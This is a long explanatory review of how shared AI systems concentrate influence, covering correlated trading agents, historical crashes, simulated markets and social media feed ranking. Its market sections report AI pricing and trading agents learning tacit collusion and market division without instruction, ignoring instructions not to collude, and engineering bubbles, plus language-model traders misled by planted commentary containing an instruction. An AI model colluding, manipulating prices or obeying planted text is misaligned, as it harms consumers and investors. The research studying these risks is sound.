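*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI system that learns from people's opinions and feeds a summary back to them. Its formula shows how such a system redistributes influence among people. For example, an AI system might learn only from what Carla writes, while Ana, Ben and Carla each give its answers a fifth of their attention. In each round, its answer is half its previous answer and half Carla's current opinion. Carla's influence would then rise from 20% to 39%, while Ana's would fall from 40% to 27% and Ben's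 from 40% to 34%. The consensus would move from $180 to $212. This would happen without Carla doing anything differently, and the system's developer might never have heard of her.

That change happens to be an improvement. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that everyone starts with equally good information, so the best available estimate is the simple average, $200, and the error has shrunk from $20 to $12. If the system had learned only from Ana, the consensus would have been $164 and the error would have grown to $36. Developers rarely know who listens to whom, so they asked whether some range of training weights would bring people closer to the best estimate in many societies, each divided into a majority and a minority. Acemoglu and colleagues found such a range only if the system updated slowly enough. A system that updates quickly learns from opinions it has just shaped and feeds their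 distortions back to people.

Golub and Jackson also proved that when everyone starts with an independent and unbiased estimate, the consensus approaches the truth as the population grows if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero. Otherwise one source's mistake continues to distort the consensus, even in a very large population. A chatbot that a fixed share of every new generation consults might keep its weight as the population grows.

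The table is hard to fill in because nobody knows how much weight each person in a country gives to every friend, newspaper and chatbot. The model also assumes that people keep the same weights forever and never notice when they hear the same information twice. For now, influence weights are more useful for working out which arrangements would be dangerous than for measuring a real one.

### How many independent decision-makers are there?

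Kohli combines concentration and correlation into a single figure, the effective number of independent decision-makers. Suppose AI agents advise millions of investors. The investors' average view will fluctuate more than it would if they thought independently, because many of them will change their minds together. The effective number is how many independent investors would produce fluctuations of the same size. If the views of N investors have an average correlation of r, the effective number is N/[1 + (N − 1)r], which approaches 1/r as N grows, so a million investors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent ones.

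To find r, Kohli uses three quantities:

- h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's personal circumstances. The remaining 1 − h comes from the model.
- ρx is the share of the model's part that is common to all suppliers.
- H is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index.

Two clients of the same supplier have everything in common except their personal circumstances, so the correlation between their agents' views is 1 − h. For clients of different suppliers it is only (1 − h)ρx. A randomly chosen pair shares a supplier with probability H, so the average correlation is (1 − h)C, where

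C = ρx + (1 − ρx)H

and the effective number of decision-makers is

1/[(1 − h)C]

Kohli sets h at 0.4 and takes ρx = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues' floor. With H = 0.66, C is 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66, or about 0.82. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.49, and the effective number is the reciprocal, about 2.0. At the concentration among business customers, it is 2.7. Even with perfectly diverse suppliers (H = 0), it is only 3.5, because the models still share almost half of their variation. Kohli confirmed the algebra, but not the inputs, by simulating 1,500 agents, which gave 1.98 and 2.68 for the first two cases.

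The least certain input is h. Kohli gives sources for H and ρx but none for h = 0.4, and lets h vary between 0.2 and 0.9 in other simulations. The table shows the formula's results across that range, with ρx held at 0.48.

| Concentration | h = 0.2 | h = 0.4 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier (H = 1) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Chatbot referrals (H = 0.66) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 12 |
| Chatbot web visits (H = 0.40) | 1.8 | 2.4 | 15 |
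| Business spending (H = 0.28) | 2.0 | 2.7 | 16 |
| Perfectly diverse suppliers (H = 0) | 2.6 | 3.5 | 21 |

Moving down a column, from a monopoly to perfect diversity, only about doubles the effective number, while moving across a row multiplies it by eight. How far agents tailor their advice to each client therefore matters much more than how many suppliers there are, but there is least evidence about tailoring. The value of ρx matters less at present levels of concentration. Kohli's alternative figure of 0.78 for ρx, based on how closely two leading models agreed about market sentiment, lowers the estimate for chatbot users from 2.0 to 1.8.

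A regulator could avoid these assumptions by measuring trades. Kohli proposes that every platform rescale each client's trades so that their variance is 1, and report only the total. For a thousand clients, the variance of the total is 1,000 if they trade independently and a million if they trade identically. A variance of 500,000 would mean they behave like two independent investors. The calculation needs only sums, so platforms could add random noise to protect their clients' privacy. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, the noise changed the answer by about 0.2%. But AI agents do not yet manage enough money for anyone to collect such data at scale.

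### Right or wrong, followed or ignored

A low effective number may be good or bad, because its inputs don't depend on whether the shared view is correct. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, models that behaved alike moved prices closer to their true value when the models had accurate information, and further away when the information was misleading. Switching everyone to one better model could also lower the risk. If the switch raised the correlation to 0.9 but cut a single model's variance from 0.021 to 0.010, the floor would fall from 0.010 to 0.009.

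Variance also misses the simplest kind of shared mistake, a consistent error, which Hägele and colleagues call bias. If every model overvalued every company by exactly 10%, the variance of the percentage errors and the floor would both be zero, even though all the investors would be overpaying.

Market shares measure visits or spending, not decisions. Kohli cites a survey of 938 American investors in March 2026, in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions but only 22% used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. Some of that 22% will have read the advice and ignored it. Acemoglu and colleagues' model includes the weight each person gives to the AI system's answers, but someone still has to estimate that weight. People's actions can differ greatly from their views. In Kohli's simulated markets, H had almost no power to predict market-wide selling.

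The measures also leave out whether customers could switch. Two markets can have the same H even if customers in one can change supplier in an afternoon, while those in the other would need a year to rebuild and retest their software. Changes in market share are a poor guide to this. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from 73.1% to 56.6% in the year to October 2026, mostly because other services grew, while its number of visits fell by only 2%. Better evidence comes from March 2026, when Claude's share of referrals rose from 1.4% to 2.9% in a month. Statcounter notes that many people attributed the jump to a boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Some consumers can evidently switch quickly when they have a reason to, but ChatGPT still had 78% of referrals that month.

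## What happens to markets when many firms rely on similar AI systems?

Nobody has yet observed a stock market in which language models do most of the trading. But automated trading rules are much older than language models, and at least three times, investors following sensible rules have together caused prices to fall when none of them wanted that.

### Three crashes before language models

Portfolio insurance was a trading rule popular with large American investors in the 1980s. A computer model calculated how much of a client's money should be in shares at each level of the market, so the manager sold as prices fell and bought as they rose. By October 1987, according to Kohli, managers ran $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under such formulas. On Monday 19 October, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 20%. Portfolio insurance managers traded mainly in futures,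 which are contracts to buy or sell later at a price agreed now. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, reports that they made roughly 40% of that day's futures sales, excluding those by market makers, whose job is to trade with everyone else.

Each client's rule made sense by itself. Together the rules could form a loop in which selling lowers prices and lower prices trigger more selling. In the simplest version, which Kohli sets out, a 1% fall causes enough automatic selling to push prices down by a further κ%. An initial fall of Δ then grows to

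Δ + κΔ + κ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − κ)

A 1% fall becomes 2% when κ = 0.5, 5% when κ = 0.8, and 20% when κ = 0.95. The value of κ rises with the share of the market that follows the rule, and if κ reaches 1, the fall has no limit in this model.

Regulators and the Chicago exchange where the futures traded disagreed about how much of the 1987 crash such a loop explains. The Securities and Exchange Commission thought portfolio insurance had concentrated and sped up the selling, and had discouraged buyers who could not tell how much more was coming. The exchange called portfolio insurance one of many sources of selling. The acting head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, said the trading records did not fit the theory of a spiral. Some other sellers did not follow the insurers' rule themselves, but expected the insurers to sell on Monday and tried to sell before them.

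In August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds held similar portfolios. They used statistical models to choose some shares to buy and others to bet against, so that movements in the whole market would roughly cancel out. Between 7 and 9 August, several of the most consistently profitable funds lost heavily, although the market barely moved on the first two days. Press reports put their losses for the month to date at 5% to 30%. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on credit investments. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and those funds then cut their own positions to limit their losses. Prices rebounded on 10 August, too late to help funds that had already sold.

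Khandani and Lo call this account tentative. They could not see the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy on public share prices and checked when it would have lost money. In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011) dated the main sell-off to the morning of 6 August, the day before the funds' heavy losses began.

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down over 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as fast, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). CNNMoney (2010) put the temporary loss at $1 trillion. Regulators traced the fall to an investor that used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

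High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts very briefly, began passing contracts to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the regulators' report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This mattered because the selling program used volume as a sign of demand. For example, if the program sells 900 contracts a minute when the volume is 10,000, it will sell 1,800 when high-frequency traders raise the volume to 20,000 by passing the same contracts back and forth, even though there are no more real buyers than before.

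Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This suggests that the fast programs were behaving as usual when they met an unusually large order. The 2010 crash is therefore a weaker precedent for the danger of similar systems than the events of 1987 or 2007. Its programs followed different rules that interacted badly, so more variety among traders would not necessarily have prevented it.

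### Better prices, until every trader reads the same falsehood

Ross and colleagues tested seven language models and found that the more capable ones behaved more alike, whoever had developed them. Their statistical model accounted for 48% or 58% of the variation between pairs of language models, depending on the benchmark used to measure capability. They suggest two possible explanations but tested neither. Capable models trained on overlapping data may pick out the same features of a situation, or training on human preferences may push different companies' models towards the same answers.

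Ross and colleagues simulated trading in one stock over 100 rounds to see when similar behaviour helps a market. The stock's true value began at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to $90 after two-thirds. Some traders were copies of one language model. Each copy received the current and recent prices, its own holdings of cash and stock, and a noisy estimate of the true value. The other traders bought and sold at random. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the difference between purchases and sales.

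The more language models took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When they made up the whole market, the average gap between the two was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet had the greatest general capability of the three but did worst because it traded most cautiously when the price was wrong.

Ross and colleagues then gave every trader eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the comments were a mixture of ordinary remarks, all of the language models' orders still moved the price in the right direction. When all eight comments claimed that the estimate of true value was 25–30% too high, the pricing error rose as language models replaced random traders, until it reached five to seven times its level in a market of random traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction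 fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

This was a severe test, because the comments were unanimous and nobody in the market had a reliable source to check them against. The comments also included an instruction to use the lower estimate, so the models may have been following that instruction rather than misjudging a share's value. People given the same false information might have done just as badly, and the random traders did better only because they read nothing. Each simulation used a single model, so the experiment cannot show whether a mixture of models would have resisted the false story. Ross and colleagues expect that a mixture would not have helped much, because traders who all read the same falsehood would make the same error whichever model they used.

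### Similar opinions or simultaneous rules?

In Kohli's simulation, AI agents manage clients' savings by trading shares in 20 large American companies. The simulation starts from the companies' actual daily returns between 1990 and 2022, and the agents' trades push prices up or down from there. Each agent assesses the shares and adjusts its client's portfolio. Many also follow automatic rules meant to protect the client. Half the agents cut their shareholdings when prices become more volatile, and three in ten halve theirs when the client's savings fall more than 15% below their peak. Clients also consult their agents more often after a large market move, which bunches the trades together.

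Kohli measures extreme selling by how far the agents' own trades push down the whole market over five days, in a case so bad that only 1% of cases are worse. The drop was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% at 5% and 2.2% at 15%. These drops were about one and a half to two times as large as under an older kind of automated adviser, which used the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates.

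Concentration among suppliers did not make extreme selling worse. When agents held strong opinions and managed 5% of the market, concentration even seemed to reduce extreme selling, from 2.1% when every agent's opinions were independent to 1.4% with one supplier. Kohli's explanation is that an agent that likes one company buys its shares with money from selling another's. Shared opinions therefore crowd investors into or out of particular companies, but cause little selling of the market as a whole. The protective rules, by contrast, make agents cut all their shares at once.

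The apparent benefit of having one supplier is less certain because it depends on Kohli's assumption that each extra order moves a price less than the one before. Under that assumption, shares that already have large unabsorbed orders react less to the rules' selling. When Kohli made prices respond in direct proportion to orders, the benefit became too small to distinguish from zero.

Kohli then tried several remedies, with agents managing 5% of the market.

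| Measure | Change in extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal suppliers instead of one dominant one | 0% |
| Opinions tailored more closely to each client | +6% |
| Large random changes to each agent's opinions | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| A limit on the agents' combined trading on heavy days | −35% |
| Different settings for each agent's protective rules | −52% |
| The last three measures together | −63% |

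The combined measures cut extreme selling by 59% to 70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried, at no measurable cost to clients. Varying the settings helped most with rules that respond to volatility. If every agent reduces its shareholdings at the same level of volatility, slower selling cannot change the common signal, but different settings make some agents react later or less. Spreading out the trades helped more with rules that respond to a client's losses. Those rules produce large, sudden sales, and slowing them pushes prices down less, which sets off fewer rules elsewhere.

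The feedback loop that some regulators blamed for the 1987 crash, in which one round of sales sets off the next, was weak in this simulation. Kohli estimated κ at only 0.06 even when every agent followed protective rules, prices responded in proportion to orders, and agents managed 20% of the market. At that value, a 1% fall would become a 1.06% fall. The agents did damage mainly by selling at the same time.

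The agents' effect also depended on the speed of the crisis. Kohli replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In the crash of early 2020, the 20 shares fell by 40% on average, and the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 with the combined measures. In the longer decline of 2008, the agents reduced the maximum fall by 1.5 percentage points, because they had sold early and were buying again before prices reached the bottom.

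Kohli and Ross et al. agree that buying from several suppliers gives little protection against an error that all the models share. When Kohli gave every agent the same falsely pessimistic view for five days, the market fell by 1.2% with one dominant supplier, as there is today, and by 1.3% with ten equal ones. Diversity helped when only one supplier's model made the error. The market then fell by about 1.1% if that supplier served 80% of agents, and by 0.2% if it served 10%.

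Ross and colleagues want regulators to test how similarly whole populations of models behave, and researchers to find ways of making capable models differ, whereas Kohli would concentrate on the automatic rules. Much of this disagreement comes from the design of the two markets. In a market with one stock, a trader's change of opinion always changes demand for the whole market, whereas with 20 stocks it usually leads the trader to swap one stock for another. Ross and colleagues' appendix also favours Kohli's view. In their simulated market, the main thing that traders using different models had in common was the cash and shares they started with, which made them reach their limits at about the same time.

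However, Kohli's agents are formulas, and their opinions are set to be about as similar as Ross and colleagues found language models' opinions to be. Real language models might produce negative opinions of stocks in general more often than these formulas do. If so, shared opinions could cause the kind of selling that Kohli attributes to shared rules.

### High prices without an agreement

Similar algorithms could also do slower damage by keeping prices high. Members of a cartel, a group of sellers that agree not to compete, usually have to communicate. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) showed that simple pricing programs can reach a similar result without communicating.

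Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a number, Q, for every combination of a situation and a price it could charge. The situation here is what each seller charged in the previous round, and Q is the program's estimate of the profit that will follow, now and later. After each round the program updates the entry for the price it chose:

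new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × highest Q in the new situation)

The value of α sets how quickly new experience replaces old estimates, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest Q, but sometimes tries another at random, which it does less often over time. The formula has no term for the rival's profit or for an agreement.

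The sellers typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day at high prices. If one undercuts the other, it earns €1,400 that day, but the rival retaliates and both earn €700 a day for the next three days. The first station gains €400 and then loses €900, so a program that records such results learns not to undercut.

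The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* inferred which stations had adopted it from abrupt shifts in their pricing, such as how often they changed prices and how fast they responded to rivals. Adopters' margins rose by about 9%, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. Where exactly two stations competed, margins stayed the same if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. The increase took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the programs having to learn. But the researchers could not see the software, so they could not confirm that it worked like Calvano and colleagues' programs, or rule out that its designers had programmed it to avoid price wars.

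Language models can skip the long period of trial and error. Fish and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano and colleagues'. Prices quickly settled above the competitive level, and apparently harmless changes in how the instructions were worded affected the size of the gap. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, cite a later experiment in which language-model agents learned to divide markets among themselves without being told to collude. They also cite evidence that telling agents not to collude may fail when collusion is profitable, but that enforcing outside rules as the agents trade can reduce collusion.

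Higher petrol prices are far from a catastrophe. The case matters because the sellers asked their programs only for profit, and the programs produced something like a cartel that nobody had proposed. This can happen without a common supplier, because each program only has to learn how its rivals respond.

### AI speculators

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) applied the same kind of learning to simulated share trading in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Speculators who know something about a share's value reduce their own profits if they all buy heavily, because the price soon reflects what they know. Without communicating, the simulated speculators learned to hold back as a cartel would, and they earned more than they would have under competition.

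*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, explains that the programs came to collude in two ways. When there was little random trading, an unusual price was a sign that someone had traded too aggressively. The programs learned that pushing the price past a certain point led the others to trade aggressively in response. When there was a lot of random trading, aggressive trades sometimes lost money by chance, and the programs stopped making them too soon. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of random trading, the programs did not collude. Wherever they did, prices reflected less information and other investors found it harder to trade without moving the price.

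More sophisticated programs can also plan. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes simulations of a market where some investors buy whatever has been rising. After good news, the planning programs bought together and pushed the price above the share's true value. The trend followers then bought too, and the programs sold to them at a profit. The programs found workable strategies when trend-following was strong, even though such a scheme should be hard to sustain. Each speculator has a reason to abandon it once the bubble is large, and the others have little means of punishing a defector if no bubble forms.

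Language models may add more trend followers to markets. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that traders built on these models extrapolate from recent price movements in simulated markets. Kohli cites research in which language models' forecasts of returns extrapolated about three times as strongly as people's.

These bubbles are a borderline case of undirected influence. No person chose them, and the programs had no shared plan, but each program learned to trade in a way that profits from a bubble. Regulators would call the same conduct manipulation if human traders agreed on it. Most of the other harms in this section, by contrast, are side effects that don't benefit the systems' users.

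Goldstein argues that experiments on trading programs carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because being in a laboratory doesn't change how a program behaves. But the laboratory markets still differ from real ones. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle into stable behavior, in a market that never changed. In real markets, rivals come and go, and a firm would probably replace a program that lost money for that long. Market data can't yet show whether the experimental results carry over because, as Goldstein notes, researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms.

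### What financial supervisors have said

The Bank of England, the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates national regulators) and the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks) have all warned that widespread use of the same AI models could make markets move together and worsen a crisis. *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That’s Terrifying* (2026), an opinion article in Advisor Perspectives, collects these warnings along with a newer paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that uses the phrase "model monocultures". The article's references date the Financial Stability Board's assessment to 2024 and the Bank of England's to April 2025.

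Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has described how a monoculture might develop as firms eventually lose any financial incentive to use a different model. Ross and colleagues similarly argue that each firm wants the most capable model available, so no firm has much reason to choose a different one, even if more variety would make the market safer. Kohli's results suggest, however, that firms could remove much of the danger by varying their rules while keeping the same models.

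Supervisors also have a separate worry, that AI companies' shares may be overpriced. DWealth.News' *Is AI Going to Crash Financial Markets?* reports that the BIS's annual report called enthusiasm for AI an emerging concern for financial stability but did not declare a bubble. If AI companies' profits disappoint, their shareholders will lose money, and companies that borrowed to build data centres may struggle to repay. This could happen even if people placed every order by hand, and having firms use different trading rules would not fix overpriced shares or excessive debt.

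The two risks could combine. Disappointing profits might start a fall in AI shares, and the resulting volatility might set off protective rules across millions of portfolios. Investigators would have to separate the losses that reflected a sensible change of mind about AI companies from those caused by the selling itself. Kohli can do this in a simulation by running the same history without the agents, but a regulator can't rerun a real crash.

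### Why markets have recovered

Apart from the three crashes and the petrol stations, the evidence in this section comes from simulated markets, which leave out many of the people who profit from correcting mistakes. When language models were the only traders in Ross and colleagues' market, no one else was there to buy the underpriced share. Kohli includes such people only indirectly, and acknowledges that they could soften a fall by buying what the agents sell or deepen it by selling first, as some institutions did in 1987. Kohli also had to assume how much of the market AI agents will manage.

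Real markets recovered from all three crashes. In 2010 the futures were nearly back to their earlier price by 3:08 p.m., less than half an hour after the steepest part of the fall. Much of the share-price movement that caused the quantitative funds' losses in 2007 reversed within days. After the 1987 crash, the Dow Jones index took about two years to regain its peak.

The recovery in 1987 also needed deliberate action. Before trading opened on 20 October, the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to supply the financial system with cash. Its officials called the heads of large New York banks to keep them lending to securities firms, which had to cover enormous losses on their futures contracts before the market opened. One bank, Citicorp, lent these firms $1.4 billion that day, compared with a usual $200 million to $400 million. Carlson thinks that without such loans some firms would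 have missed their payments and trading would probably have been severely disrupted. Companies also promised to buy back their own shares. The people who took these steps had a night to think, and they did not depend on the formulas that were selling.

The Flash Crash's losses were ten times the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe in the survey of 272 experts, but the market recovered most of them by the end of the afternoon. A market crash would have to do lasting damage outside the market to be catastrophic in a more serious sense, for example by bankrupting banks and the businesses that rely on them. Neither Ross and colleagues' simulation nor Kohli's includes banks.

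## What do recommendation systems and chatbots do to public opinion?

Nobody profits as directly from correcting a mistaken public opinion as investors can from buying shares that a sell-off has priced too low. A change in opinion is also harder to see than a fall in prices. AI systems affect opinion mainly through recommendation systems, which choose the posts people see on social media, and chatbots, which answer people's questions and help them write. Researchers have tested several recommendation systems in large experiments, but there is less evidence on chatbots, and it is more recent.

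### How a feed ranks posts

A feed is the stream of posts that a social media app shows when someone opens it. In the notes to its published code, X (2026) describes how its main feed works:

1. The system looks up what the user has recently liked, replied to and shared, and which accounts the user follows.
2. It collects recent posts from those accounts, along with posts from elsewhere on X that resemble what the user has engaged with before.
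3. It discards duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
4. An AI model predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post, such as liking it, replying, lingering on it or reporting it.
5. The system combines these predictions into a score, lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and shows the highest-scoring posts first.

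The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w₁₅P₁₅

Each P is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives to that action. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower.

The weights can matter as much as the predictions. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reconstructs a formula, introduced by Facebook in 2018, that gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. Facebook cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020. The table applies both weights to two invented posts, counting a like as 1 and ignoring all other actions.

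| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reshare | Score in 2018 | Score in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 0.1% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Angry rumour | 3% | 1% | 0.33 | 0.045 |

The rumour appears well above the photo under the first formula and below it under the second. Twitter, now X, also favoured posts that start conversations. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that in 2023 a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets in the ranking.

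Most platforms base these predictions on how similar users reacted to similar posts. They judge similarity mainly from past behaviour, because they have so much data on it. Narayanan calculates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of over half a million reactions. The predictions are still poor for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts. But the systems are good at finding posts that will do well with a large audience.

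A user's response to each recommendation becomes new training data. The system learns more from quick reactions, such as watching a video to the end, than from considered ones, such as answering a survey, because quick reactions are far more common. A person who lingers on an infuriating video teaches the system to show more like it, even if they later regret watching. Small differences in engagement also compound, so a post that is 10% more engaging than another by the same author may reach a hundred times as many people.

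Authors can see which of their posts spread, and they adapt. Some publish more often, hoping that a few posts will spread widely. A former social media producer for Fox News said that the channel deliberately posted divisive material because it drew comments. The system then learns from the reactions to this new material, and the cycle repeats.

### Facebook's unintended result

This loop can make the public more divided without anyone in it wanting that. Readers want something interesting, authors want an audience, and the company wants both to come back. Even the Fox News producer described division as a means of getting comments, and the formula counts a furious comment the same as a friendly one.

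Facebook's stated aim in 2018 was to show people more from friends and family and less from brands and the media. In 2019 it realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful content. Posts that provoked outrage had gained reach, the opposite of what the company intended. In response, it gave reshares less weight but kept the weight of comments high, which Narayanan thinks may have rewarded divisive posts again. He thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of these systems, because the systems are extremely complex and engineers can adjust only a few settings.

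However, Facebook had more control than it chose to use. It later trained a model to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world". Demoting those posts worked, but people then opened the app less often, so the company adopted a weaker version. After that, the harm was a known side effect of a commercial decision, even if nobody intended it.

### What engagement ranking shows people

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of Twitter's ranking beyond people's own choices of whom to follow. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown the user, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets in random order, without knowing which set each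 tweet came from.

The results are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely ratings spread around their average. A shift of 0.1 SD moves something from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17 SD.

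Users rated the political tweets that the algorithm chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological list, although Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the selection was less angry and less partisan. But it was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Some of the division therefore comes from what people knowingly choose.

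This experiment measured reactions to individual tweets, at one moment. It could not show whether anyone's opinions had changed a week later.

### The 2020 election experiments

Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested for lasting changes in opinion during the 2020 American presidential election. Meta covered the research costs but could not block publication of the results. The experiments ran from late September to late December, with users who had agreed to take part.

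Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, posts with uncivil content fell by 43%, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. But users' political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

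Another experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which cut the political news they saw by more than half. This reduced their knowledge of the news but did not significantly change their political attitudes.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people become more extreme by hearing mainly from their own side. In an experiment among 23,377 users, the researchers reduced the share of content from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%. None of eight attitude measures changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

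Critics objected to the timing of Guess and colleagues' comparison between chronological and ranked feeds. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents, told Stars and Stripes (2023) that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups, which would have filled a chronological feed with problematic posts. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, noted that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election, some of them intended to make untrustworthy news less visible. They found that such news's share of all news views fell by about 24% during that period. The study had therefore compared the chronological feed partly with a ranked feed that showed less untrustworthy news than usual.

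The criticism mainly affects the finding about untrustworthy content. It casts less doubt on the finding that attitudes stayed about the same after three months of a different feed. The project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why. Three months might be too short, the platforms might already have had their effect, or people might get much of their information elsewhere.

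### Turning the algorithm on

An experiment on X supports the second explanation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effect of switching in each direction.

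People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations overall. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching in the other direction had no such effect. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

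Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users then followed them. People who later leave the ranked feed still follow the accounts they found there, so turning the algorithm off does not undo its effect. This could also explain why the chronological feeds in the Meta experiments made so little difference. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, and only about 1,200 participants started with one.

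The results from X and Meta conflict less than they seem to. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found effects on political opinions of 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, about the smallest that Nyhan and colleagues could have ruled out in their Meta study. Gauthier's team told PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026) that such effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared in only seven weeks, whereas people have used ranked feeds for years.

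It is unclear whether anyone directed X's influence. Its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump about a year after the experiment, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. However, they cite research which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. Ranking by engagement could produce such a bias without anyone choosing it.

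### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, moved only the most hostile political posts in people's X feeds. The paper is a preprint of a study that *Science* published in 2025. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds without the company's help. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four counted as hostile.

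The experiment took ten days in the summer of 2024. Participants used an unaltered feed for three days. For the next week, some had hostile posts moved far down their feeds, others had extra ones added, and control groups had no change. They rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made participants 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. According to the researchers, Americans' feelings towards the other party took about three years to cool by 2.1 degrees.

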